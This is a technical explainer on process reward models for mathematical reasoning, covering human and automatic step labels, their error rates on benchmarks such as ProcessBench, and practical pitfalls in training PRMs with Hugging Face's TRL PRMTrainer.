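# Training process reward models: step labels, open-source trainers and use in reinforcement learning

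## What a process reward model does, and how people label steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution written by a language model, which can write out its working before it gives an answer. An outcome reward model (ORM), the older design, gives one score to the whole solution. Developers usually make either one by training a language model further on labeled solutions. Most of the work concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and one mistake can invalidate every later step.

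For example, Mia buys four notebooks at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Here is a wrong solution, with invented scores like those a good PRM would give.

| Step | PRM score |
| --- | --- |
| The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 0.98 |
| The change is 20 − 12 = 9 dollars. | 0.04 |
| The answer is 9. | 0.03 |

An ORM would output a single score for all three lines, say 0.05, which is enough to reject the solution but doesn't show which line is wrong. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both models formally. For a problem q and a solution x, an ORM computes p = ORM(q, x), the probability that the final answer in x is correct. A PRM computes pₜ = PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ), a prediction of whether step xₜ is correct given the problem and the steps before it.

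The difference matters most when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. Suppose the language model writes 4 × 3 = 14 and then 20 − 14 = 8. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 8 dollars is right. A developer who labels ORM training data by checking final answers will label this solution correct, while a person labeling steps will mark the first line wrong. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for high-school competition problems (MATH) and 51.8% for Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH).

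Developers use PRM scores in two ways. The first is to have a language model write many solutions to one problem and keep the one with the best score. The second is to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model (the policy) to make high-reward output more likely. A PRM can then supply a reward at every step, whereas an ORM supplies one at the end. Developers separately choose whether to sum the step rewards or combine them another way.

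### From step scores to a verdict

To rank whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product is the probability that every step is correct. A common alternative is to use the minimum, which rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step. For Mia's change, the product is about 0.001 and the minimum is 0.03, so a developer using either rule would reject the solution.

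Taking the product of the step scores can rank solutions differently from taking the minimum. Eight steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.95. Three steps at 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99 have a product of 0.69 and a minimum of 0.70. The short solution ranks higher by product despite its doubtful step, but lower by minimum. This is because multiplying penalizes length even when no single step looks bad.

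Best-of-N is the older test of a reward model. A language model writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N and needs no reward model. Because best-of-N checks only final answers, a PRM gets full credit for picking a solution that reached the right answer by luck.

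ProcessBench measures the step judgments directly. It holds 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and for each one the model under test must give the position of the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. For a PRM this requires a cutoff. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. The headline number is an F1 score: the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one. (The usual F1 in machine learning combines precision and recall, so the name can mislead.)

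*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PRM that found the right error position in 53.1% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and accepted 95.3% of the error-free ones. The F1 of these two scores is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2, while their plain average is 74.2. A model that accepted every solution would score 0% on the faulty solutions and 100% on the error-free ones, for an F1 of 0.

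### The PRM800K recipe

The first large comparison of step labels with answer labels came half a year before PRM800K and found little difference between them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. The cleaned dataset had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The researchers used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong for 14.1% of problems with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among the chosen solutions with correct answers, 3.5% of the PRM's and 4.4% of the ORM's contained a bad step, and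 the ranges across raters overlap almost entirely.

One reason may be that their ORM had learned more than its labels contained, since its scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Grade-school problems also produce few solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so checking the answer is nearly as good as checking the steps.

Lightman's team at OpenAI tried again with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. To get solutions divided into steps, they prompted the base version of GPT-4 with a few examples to solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them for one pass. The fine-tuning was meant only to teach the model to put each step on a new line, and this one model wrote every solution that people labeled. ProcessBench used solutions from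 twelve models that formatted their work differently, so it had to divide them into steps afterwards by removing all line breaks and having another language model add paragraph breaks.

Labelers rated each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral in doubtful cases, such as a valid step that was a poor idea or one that was subtly misleading. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral ratings so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they trained their own PRM on the data.

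For example, in one record from the public data, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps. The labeler rated the first two steps neutral because they only state a plan, and the third negative because it factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴ instead of 2⁶ · 5⁵. The labeler also rated four alternative versions of the third step. The job ended there, after a little over four and a half minutes, and the remaining 13 steps have no label.

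Stopping at the first error was deliberate. It simplifies the comparison with an ORM, because both kinds of label then show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. It also saves labor and avoids having to judge the steps that follow a mistake. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2, there is no good answer to whether the later steps are correct. The ProcessBench task is to find only the earliest error because of this ambiguity.

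The team also chose which solutions people saw. Obvious errors teach a PRM little, so they looked for convincing wrong-answer solutions, meaning ones that the current PRM scored highly although the final answer was wrong. In each such solution the PRM must have overrated at least one step. They retrained the PRM several times during collection and used the newest version to choose the next batch. (The 20! solution had a PRM score of only 0.011, so not everything that reached a labeler was convincing.)

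The team could not afford to repeat the collection with human labelers to measure how much this selection helped, so they simulated it, using their large PRM to provide the labels and training a much smaller model on them. Selecting convincing mistakes made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels from uniform sampling. The real collection also retrained the selecting model between rounds, but in the simulation this was unstable and brought no gain.

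The team screened labelers with the same 30 questions and later mixed in solutions whose labels it had already settled, to check that labelers still agreed with those labels. Labelers could also flag a step, report a broken problem or give up.

The resulting training set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, which leaves 500 for evaluation. Testing a model trained on PRM800K on the full MATH test set therefore includes problems from its training data.

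### The comparison on MATH

The GPT-4-based model generated up to 1,860 solutions for each of the 500 remaining problems. Using the PRM to pick a solution solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions per problem increased.

The comparison between the large PRM and the ORM was not controlled, as Lightman and colleagues point out. The ORM had trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large as PRM800K and without its bias toward wrong answers. They therefore ran a second experiment on small models with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute. All the reward models in this experiment trained on the same solutions, with either step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the large PRM, or labels from checking the final answer. Step labels gave the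 best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the PRM also clearly beat answer checking, which the team attributed to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. I find this experiment more persuasive than the headline results, but its step labels came from a PRM, so it shows that they help when their source is consistent, and human labelers are not always consistent.

 

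The PRM's lead also held outside MATH. On 234 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

These figures are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On MATH, majority voting reached 87.1%, and a PRM they trained on PRM800K reached 86.9%. Across seven benchmarks, the PRM averaged 64.9% and majority voting 66.2%; choosing a correct solution whenever one was available would have averaged 74.7%. The 2023 result shows that step labels can make a better reward model than answer labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a PRM will beat majority voting when the solutions come from a stronger model and only a few are sampled.

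### What the labels cost, and what they miss

Labeling every step by hand takes about N × n × m judgments for N problems with n solutions each and m steps per solution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that an ORM needs only the N answers when each problem has one known answer. The paper also compared three human labelers on 116 samples, and each pair agreed on 88 to 91% of them.

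Harder problems make labeling slower and the labels less reliable. ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions they labeled because no three out of five annotators could agree. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Grading 1,860 steps took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including reviews. At that rate, 800,000 labels would take more than 200,000 hours. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same error-finding task in *Hard2Verify*.

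*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) criticizes PRM800K for its coarse three-way ratings, its restriction to mathematics and the room it leaves for unreliable labels. PRM800K also covers only 12,000 problems, and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) suggests that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels. However, the more varied dataset in that paper's comparison also had a different labeler, so the effect of variety is hard to isolate.

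Stopping at the first error is the labeling practice that has become most outdated, because newer models often notice a mistake and correct it. For that reason, *VisualPRM* (2025) had people label every step in VisualProcessBench, its benchmark of problems that include images. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) counts 26,950 labeled steps in 2,866 solutions.

Language models that use tools such as search engines and command lines need another labeling rule. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 human labels on 1,000 runs of such models. After an error, annotators also mark every step that depends on it as wrong, until the model corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated subtask. They mark reasonable exploration that leads nowhere as neutral. Two annotators labeled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. *CUARewardBench*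 (2025), which covers models that operate a computer, saves labor by having people label only the key actions.

These newer collections are mostly benchmarks and are far too small to replace PRM800K as training data. Companies may have larger ones. *StepWiser* (2025) notes that most human step labels are used for proprietary models and are unavailable to outsiders. Recent projects that need training data in new fields tend to use human reviewers for only part of the work. For data analysis, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) had experts verify explanations of common errors, which were then added to the prompt of the language model that assigned the final step labels. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers biology protocols, had two reviewers with biological expertise check each sample that the team collected itself. Samples from an existing dataset received only labels from a language model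 and automatic checks.

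## Automatic step labels and their errors

If the final answer to a problem is known, a program can label the steps of a solution without human labelers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step t, their program gives the problem and the first t steps to a language model called the completer. The completer writes N continuations (rollouts), each ending in a final answer, and the program compares these answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise.

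The example below applies the procedure to the wrong solution about Mia's change, with N = 8 and invented rollout counts. The correct answer is 8 dollars.

| Solution cut after | Rollouts that reach 8 dollars | Soft label | Hard label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The change is 20 − 12 = 9 dollars. | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| The answer is 9. | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0 |

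In one of the eight rollouts after the second step, the completer redid the subtraction and got 8, which is enough to give a false statement a hard label of 1.

*Math-Shepherd* labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, with N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer. Its PRM got 47.0% of MATH problems right when choosing among 256 DeepSeek-67B solutions per problem, against 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K on MATH. The paper attributes this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which is much stronger than the models being tested.

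They also labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the method. With a 70B completer and four rollouts per step (N = 4), 86% of the hard labels were correct. Accuracy fell with more rollouts.

### Searching for the first error

Labeling every step of a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 rollouts. OmegaPRM, the algorithm in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, needs fewer because it looks only for the first error, which is also where the PRM800K labelers stopped. It cuts a solution with a wrong final answer in the middle and samples rollouts from there. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half the same way. If all of them fail, it searches the first half. The 16-step solution then takes four cuts, or 32 rollouts. With M steps and k rollouts per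 cut, the number of rollouts falls from order kM to order k log M.

OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them. A rollout with a wrong answer is a new faulty solution, so the algorithm can search it next instead of generating another. It prefers short wrong-answer rollouts that start from a point where most rollouts succeed, since these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same compute, labeling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search saves only a factor of four on a 16-step solution, so most of the gain presumably comes from the reuse. The labels come from at most 12,000 problems, and the team trained on a random tenth of the labels.

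*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) speeds up the search a little more. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first error correlated strongly with the problem's difficulty, so the algorithm uses difficulty to choose where to cut first. In the paper's worked example, this finds the error in two cuts instead of three.

Binary search makes a wrong label more harmful. If every rollout from a correct midpoint fails, the algorithm searches a half that contains no error and marks a correct step as wrong. To make this less likely, OmegaPRM first ran 32 rollouts on each problem and dropped the problems where none or all of them succeeded.

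### Asking a language model instead

In the other automatic method, LLM-as-a-judge, a developer gives a language model the problem and the solution and asks it directly whether each step is correct. This method needs no known answer and no rollouts.

The labels can only be as good as the judge. Judges vary a lot, and a model that is good at solving problems is not necessarily good at checking solutions. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, list ProcessBench F1 scores for several prompted models. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scores 45.5, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 61.2, and o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, 87.9.

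### Why rollout labels err

A rollout label measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. Zhang and colleagues describe rollouts as training a value model, which predicts future success, while a PRM is supposed to judge the current step.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate. If a single rollout succeeds with probability r, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* also notes. This is the chance that the hard label is 1:

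| Success chance per rollout | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | more than 99% |

A step from which each rollout has a 10% chance of success could be a wrong step that the completer occasionally recovers from, or a correct step in a problem that the completer can rarely solve. The formula treats them alike, so with eight rollouts the wrong step gets a label of 1 in 57% of cases, and the correct step gets a label of 0 in 43%. Doubling N to 16 raises the first error rate to 81% and cuts the second to 19%. The labels in *Math-Shepherd* probably got worse above N = 4 because GSM8K is easy for a 70B completer, so extra rollouts mostly add chances to recover from a mistake. *Math-Shepherd* also attributes the decline to false positives. Soft labels don't solve the problem, since a label of 0.1 could still describe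 either kind of step.

A label in Hugging Face's *PRM Trainer*, the documentation for the PRM tool in the open-source library TRL, looks like a case of this. In the example problem, a class has 45 students, of whom a third are under 11 and two-fifths are between 11 and 13, and the task is to find how many are 13 or older. The right answer is 45 − 15 − 18 = 12. The first step of the sample solution is that a third of the class is under 11 because "11 - 1/3 = 7", and it has the label True. The next two steps, which lead to an answer of 20, have the label False. The documentation doesn't explain the first label, but I suspect a completer ignored the 7, took a third of 45 and finished correctly. The small PRM in the example predicts all three labels, including True for the nonsensical first step, and the documentation presents this as a success.

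*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a full example of such a recovery. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares whose difference is 133, and the partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues with these factors and gets a fraction. A strong completer switches to 19 × 7 because the first factors don't give whole numbers, and it reaches the correct answer, 205. The same wrong step would therefore get a different label depending on the completer.

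Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied where these errors occur by running four open completers on the human-labeled solutions in ProcessBench. The rollouts that put the first error too early were usually on problems the completer rarely solved. When rollouts put it too late, the stronger Qwen completer was usually good at the problem. Most of the late labels were only a few steps off.

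On harder problems, the labels' accuracy is well below 86%. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. The hard labels matched the human labels on only 61 to 67% of the steps.

### Comparing the label sources

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training the same 7B model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four datasets. Two of them, the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set of their own, had rollout labels. For the third, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the steps of the solutions in their own set. The fourth was PRM800K. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and by using it to pick the best of eight solutions on seven mathematics benchmarks.

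| Training labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Qwen team's rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Only the second and third rows are a controlled comparison, because they use the same solutions. The other two datasets differ in their problems, their size and the models that wrote the solutions. PRM800K did best on ProcessBench despite being the smallest dataset, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of human labeling.

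In the controlled pair, the PRM with rollout labels did better than the PRM with judge labels on grade-school problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9, but worse on the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, with 19.8 against 36.1. It accepted only 54% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM with judge labels accepted 95%. This would be expected if the completer often fails after a correct step on a hard problem.

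The sources rank differently on best-of-8, with the team's own rollout labels first. The four PRMs' scores differ by only 1.6 points, however, and none beat majority voting at 66.2%. There is also reason to expect rollout labels to do relatively well here because, like best-of-8, they reward reaching the right final answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer but a faulty step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8%, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

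### Consensus filtering, and hard or soft labels

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge gave the same location for the first error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

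The released version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on about 1.5 million filtered solutions and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The 72B judge that helped filter its data scored only 61.2, so the PRM did more than copy the judge. It also beat majority voting in best-of-8, 67.6% to 66.2%.

Hard and soft labels both gave an F1 of 40.2 on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on filtered data. The team's explanation is that a correct step should have a label of 1, and a soft label of, say, 0.6 only reflects how hard the rest of the problem was for the completer. Results also got worse as the team raised the number of successful rollouts required for a positive label above one.

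Other teams report conflicting results on soft and hard labels. *Math-Shepherd* found no substantial difference. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (the OmegaPRM paper), soft labels gave 70.1% step accuracy and hard labels 63.3%. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, hard labels scored about three points higher on VisualProcessBench, even without filtering. I would give more weight to the results that favor hard labels, because they come from benchmarks where people labeled the steps. The OmegaPRM paper describes its test set only as a small one built from MATH test problems.

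### Repairing rollout labels

Consensus filtering needs a large judge. Ding and colleagues tried to do without one by using the completer's own success rate on each problem, which they call self-confidence. Their method, SCAN, has three parts:

- It runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with right answers go into the training data as fully correct if the completer usually solves the problem.
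- It uses soft labels for the two steps before the apparent first error, because the true error is often slightly earlier. Other steps get hard labels.
- It divides each soft label by the completer's self-confidence, with a maximum of 1. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed after a step. If the completer solves the problem 80% of the time from scratch, the label is 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31, which suggests that the step did some damage. If it solves the problem only 25% of the time, the label is 1.

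With a completer of only 1.5B parameters and 101,000 solutions, the resulting PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as with PRM800K. Adding data from two larger completers, for 197,000 solutions in total, raised this to 59.1. Ding and colleagues put the inference cost at 6% of ordinary rollout labeling. (Their headline gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, starts from an untrained model prompted as a judge, so it isn't the gain over ordinary rollout labels.)

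SCAN has not fixed the problem with hard questions, though. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the better SCAN model accepts only 48% of the error-free solutions, against 87% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. The SCAN model's higher average comes from finding more of the errors.

Xie and colleagues target false positives. A 7B judge reads each successful rollout and checks whether the completer reached the answer by correcting the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This is easier than judging the mathematics, since the judge only has to spot the correction. The method raised the ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3.

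They then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from the PRM's own score with that score, and trained again. Three rounds of this raised the ProcessBench F1 to 57.4. The method assumes that when the PRM and a label strongly disagree, the label is more likely to be wrong. That is a bold assumption, since the corrected labels still matched human ones on only about 70% of steps, and training a PRM on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes.

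*Athena* uses two completers, one weak and one strong, and keeps only the steps where their hard labels agree. A step is probably correct if even the weak completer can reach the right answer from it, and probably wrong if even the strong one can't. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate and the strong one's were 83.4% accurate, while the labels they agreed on were 94.1% accurate.

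*Athena* used this filter to train a PRM for problems with images. In best-of-8 on the MathVista benchmark, the PRM scored 75.2% when trained on 5,000 filtered samples and 75.5% when trained on 300,000 ordinary ones. The filter explains only part of this result, because most of the 300,000 samples were redundant. In a version of the experiment without extra copies of the negative examples, 5,000 random samples reached 73.6% and 5,000 filtered ones 74.8%.

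One might also distrust positive labels that rest on only one or two successful rollouts out of 16. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* calls these pseudo-positives, but finds that turning them into negatives makes the PRM worse: for one of its two base models, F1 on VisualProcessBench fell from 65.1 to 63.0. Some of these steps are correct steps in hard problems. It works better to leave such solutions out. The paper ranks each solution by

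(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R,

where p is the share of steps with a positive label and R is the average success share of those steps. The score is high for solutions that mix correct and incorrect steps and whose positive labels rest on many successful rollouts. Training on the top 10% gave 65.5, slightly above the full dataset, while a random 10% gave 62.9. The other base model needed the top 25% to match the full data.

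### Which labels to use

PRM800K is the clear first choice for mathematics on a small budget because it is free and beat every unrepaired automatic source on ProcessBench. A developer who needs labels on a newer model's solutions to problems with known answers can add SCAN-style rollouts. SCAN's 101,000-solution dataset took about 174 GPU hours to produce.

When answers are known and the budget is larger, the best-supported choice is to label steps with both rollouts and a strong judge, keep the solutions where the two agree, and train on hard labels. This recipe scored 73.5, compared with 57 to 59 for the repairs that use no large judge, but it also used many more solutions. Using rollout labels alone makes most sense when the PRM is only used to pick solutions with correct final answers.

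Ordinary rollout labeling needs known answers. Without them, a judge is the natural choice, though uPRM and ScalePRM also work without known answers. Rollout labeling is still possible if a stronger model writes the reference solutions, as in Argilla's *Create datasets to train a Process Reward Model using Math-Shepherd*, a guide to an open-source labeling pipeline. In the guide's small version, a 70B model writes the references and an 8B model writes the candidate solutions and rollouts. In the large version, one 72B model writes all three, so if its reference answer is wrong, rollouts that make the same mistake will count as successes.

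Judges are probably the better option in more cases now than when these comparisons were made. The Qwen team's judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench at a time when o1-mini already scored 87.9, and today's models are much stronger. For anyone who can afford a good reasoning model, it makes sense to try its labels alone before paying for rollouts, after checking them against some human labels. A small check can be enough. *Math-Shepherd* found with 160 hand-labeled steps that extra rollouts were making its labels worse.

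## Training and checking the model with open-source code

Once the steps are labeled, a developer has to adapt a language model to output a score for each step. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its final layer normally predicts the next token. Common PRM designs take the score at the last token of each step and differ mainly in what they do with that final layer.

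### Three designs and their losses

The first design is the one in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. It replaces the final layer with a new one, called a head, that outputs two numbers, z₀ for "wrong" and z₁ for "correct". The step's score is

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)).

The loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p if a step's label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0, where p is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. For a step with label 0, the loss is 2.3 if p is 0.9 and 0.1 if p is 0.1.

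The second design keeps the language model's architecture unchanged and trains the model to write a verdict on each step. In the format shown in the model card *math-shepherd-mistral-7b-prm*, every step ends with a marker, the Cyrillic syllable "ки", and the model predicts either "+" or "-" as the next token. The formula for the score is the same, except that z₁ and z₀ are now the model's existing outputs for "+" and "-". *Supervised Training for PRMs*, a guide from the open-source project OpenR, uses the same format with five consecutive newlines as the marker. RLHFlow, a third project, formats the solution as a chat with one step per message, and the model replies to each with "+" or "-". Since this is ordinary next-token prediction, a general fine-tuning library can train such a PRM without special code.

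The scoring code on the Math-Shepherd model card may not work with other models. It looks up the token numbers for "+" and "-" by encoding the two together and dropping the first token. Mistral's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds a token at the start of the text, so the code drops only that. With a tokenizer that adds no such token, the code would drop the "+" instead.

Zhang and colleagues used a third design for the Qwen PRMs, a head of two linear layers that outputs one number s. They trained it with cross-entropy on hard labels and with squared error, (s − y)², on soft labels y. If scores stay between 0 and 1, one wrong label can add at most 1 to the squared error, but cross-entropy has no upper limit.

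The model's output format seems to matter less than its training labels. On ProcessBench, the original Math-Shepherd PRM, which predicts "+" or "-", has an F1 of 31.5. Zhang and colleagues' model, which has a scalar head, scored 28.9 when trained on data from the same source and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K. The comparison with the original is rough because that model also started from a different base model.

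### Steps after the first error

Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labeled 0, so the example of Mia's change would end at "The change is 20 − 12 = 9 dollars". Like the PRM800K team, they saw little point in judging steps that follow a mistake, and they thought keeping those steps could confuse the model.

The drawback is that the PRM never learns how to score steps that follow a mistake. This does little harm when a developer ranks solutions by the product or minimum of the step scores, because the wrong step has already lowered the overall score. It's a bigger problem if the policy often corrects its own mistakes.

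OpenR's sample row keeps these steps. The second of its six steps is labeled "-", and the four after it are labeled "+". The second step is 3p + e = 124, which is a correct equation for the prices in the problem, so the "-" looks like a labeling error too.

### How TRL's PRMTrainer works

TRL's PRMTrainer takes a dataset with three columns: "prompt" for the problem, "completions" for the list of steps and "labels" for one label per step. It tokenizes the prompt and each step separately, adds a separator after every step (a newline by default) and joins the pieces. It also gives each token a label. The last token of each separator gets the label of the step before it, and every other token gets −100, which the loss function ignores.

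Hugging Face's test file for the trainer includes a row with two steps. The problem asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The first step states that 11 is greater than 8, with the label True, and the second concludes that 9.11 is greater than 9.8, with the label False. The test uses a toy tokenizer that keeps the lists short:

| Part of the row | Tokens | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of text | 0 | −100 |
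| Prompt | 465, 6766, 318, 298 | −100, −100, −100, −100 |
| Step 1 | 4, 322, 12 | −100, −100, −100 |
| Separator | 1030 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 4995, 11, 22 | −100, −100, −100 |
| Separator | 1030 | 0 |

The model reads all 13 tokens, but the loss depends on only two of them. Because the model reads from left to right, its score for step 1 can't depend on step 2, and one pass over the text scores every step. If the separator is two tokens long, only the second has the label.

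By default, the trainer makes three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of eight rows per GPU, and it cuts each row off at 1,024 tokens. An optional setting masks every label except the last step's, which makes the resulting model close to an ORM. Hugging Face's documented run trains Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a tenth of the Math-Shepherd data, which takes about an hour on eight GPUs. This is a reasonable way to test a setup, but a model this small trained on those labels is unlikely to be a good PRM.

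### Traps in the code

Several mistakes are easy to make with PRMTrainer, and most of them produce no error message.

**Soft labels.** Hugging Face's documentation, including the August 2026 version, allows labels to be floats. In its source code from August 2025, however, the trainer converts each label to an integer, so 0.75 becomes 0 and only a label of exactly 1 stays positive. If the label is the fraction of eight rollouts that succeed, a step counts as correct only when all eight do, although Zhang and colleagues got their best results by requiring just one. Until a developer has checked the installed version, it's safer to convert soft labels to 0 or 1 before training. Training on the soft labels themselves also needs a different loss, because the two-class loss expects a class number.

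In training, the first step follows the prompt with nothing in between, but the documented script for using the finished model puts a newline there. The August 2026 documentation has the same script. Adding a newline to the end of every training prompt removes the mismatch.

**Merged tokens.** The same script joins the whole text before tokenizing it, while the training code tokenizes the steps and separators separately. Some tokenizers merge a full stop and the newline after it into a single token. The model would then have to score the step at a token that never had a label in training. Tokenizing the pieces separately, as the trainer does, avoids this.

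**Truncation.** Cutting a row at the default limit of 1,024 tokens also removes the labels after the cutoff. When the test file shortens the row above to nine tokens, the label for step 2 disappears. If a solution's first error comes after the cutoff, only correct steps remain, so truncation removes negative labels more often than positive ones. Reasoning models often write solutions of many thousands of tokens, so the default is too short for them. The 2025 version also kept only the last 512 tokens of a long prompt, which could remove the start of the problem, but the 2026 documentation no longer lists that setting.

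**LoRA** trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It needs the task type for token classification (TOKEN_CLS); other types cause silent bugs, according to Hugging Face's example script. A sample command in that script lacks a line-continuation mark just before the LoRA options, so pasting it into a terminal starts training the full model at ten times the default learning rate.

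You can quickly catch the first and fourth of these problems by printing a few processed rows, including the longest, and checking that the number of labels other than −100 equals the number of steps and that the label values match the dataset. For the separator and merged tokens, you can compare the token list from training with the one from the scoring script. Both checks are worth repeating after every TRL upgrade.

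### Which libraries still train PRMs

Support for PRMs in the large libraries has shrunk. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, PRMTrainer moved to TRL's experimental module in version 0.26.0, in late 2025, so older scripts need a new import path. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, anything in this module may change or disappear in any release without prior deprecation. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* still listed the trainer under reward modeling, marked as experimental.

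OpenRLHF, another widely used library, went further and removed its PRM trainer. Version 0.4.5 added PRM training with hard labels, according to the changelog in Safety's *Openrlhf*, and the README still listed the feature in late 2025. OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, which covers version 0.10.2, advises users who need the PRM trainer to pin an older release.

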